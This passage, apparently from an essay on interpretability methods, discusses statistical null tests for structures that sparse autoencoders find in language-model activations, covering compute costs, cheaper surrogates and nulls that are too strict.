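Some researchers would rather improve their methods than add statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of these improvements, such as random baselines and limits on the power of probes, are themselves statistical remedies. A null for the structure is less important to researchers who judge an explanation by its usefulness for a practical task, but they still need a baseline and an estimate of uncertainty to compare usefulness. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses. This seems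 right, as long as researchers present a ring they noticed in a plot as a hypothesis.

A more practical objection is that the test takes too much compute. Méloux and colleagues point out that several nulls, such as shuffled labels or a random rotation, need at most one pass through the model. But these nulls don't repeat the SAE's search for features. If each SAE needed 500 million tokens, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 20 surrogates would need 10 billion. Gaussian surrogates at least save the compute of running the language model. Researchers could also train smaller SAEs on less text, for both the real activations and the surrogates. The comparison would remain fair, but it would apply only to structure that small SAEs can find.

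A null can also be too strict. Suppose the researchers want to preserve token identity, so they replace every activation with the average for its token plus Gaussian noise. If the ring consists of the seven days of the week, the averages for those tokens already form it. Every surrogate will then contain the ring, and the real ring will fail the test.

Such a failure is informative if the researchers use several increasingly strict nulls. If the ring scores higher than the Gaussian activations and the models with random weights and embeddings, but not higher than the surrogates with token averages, they can report that training arranged the words in a ring and that context does not make the ring rounder.
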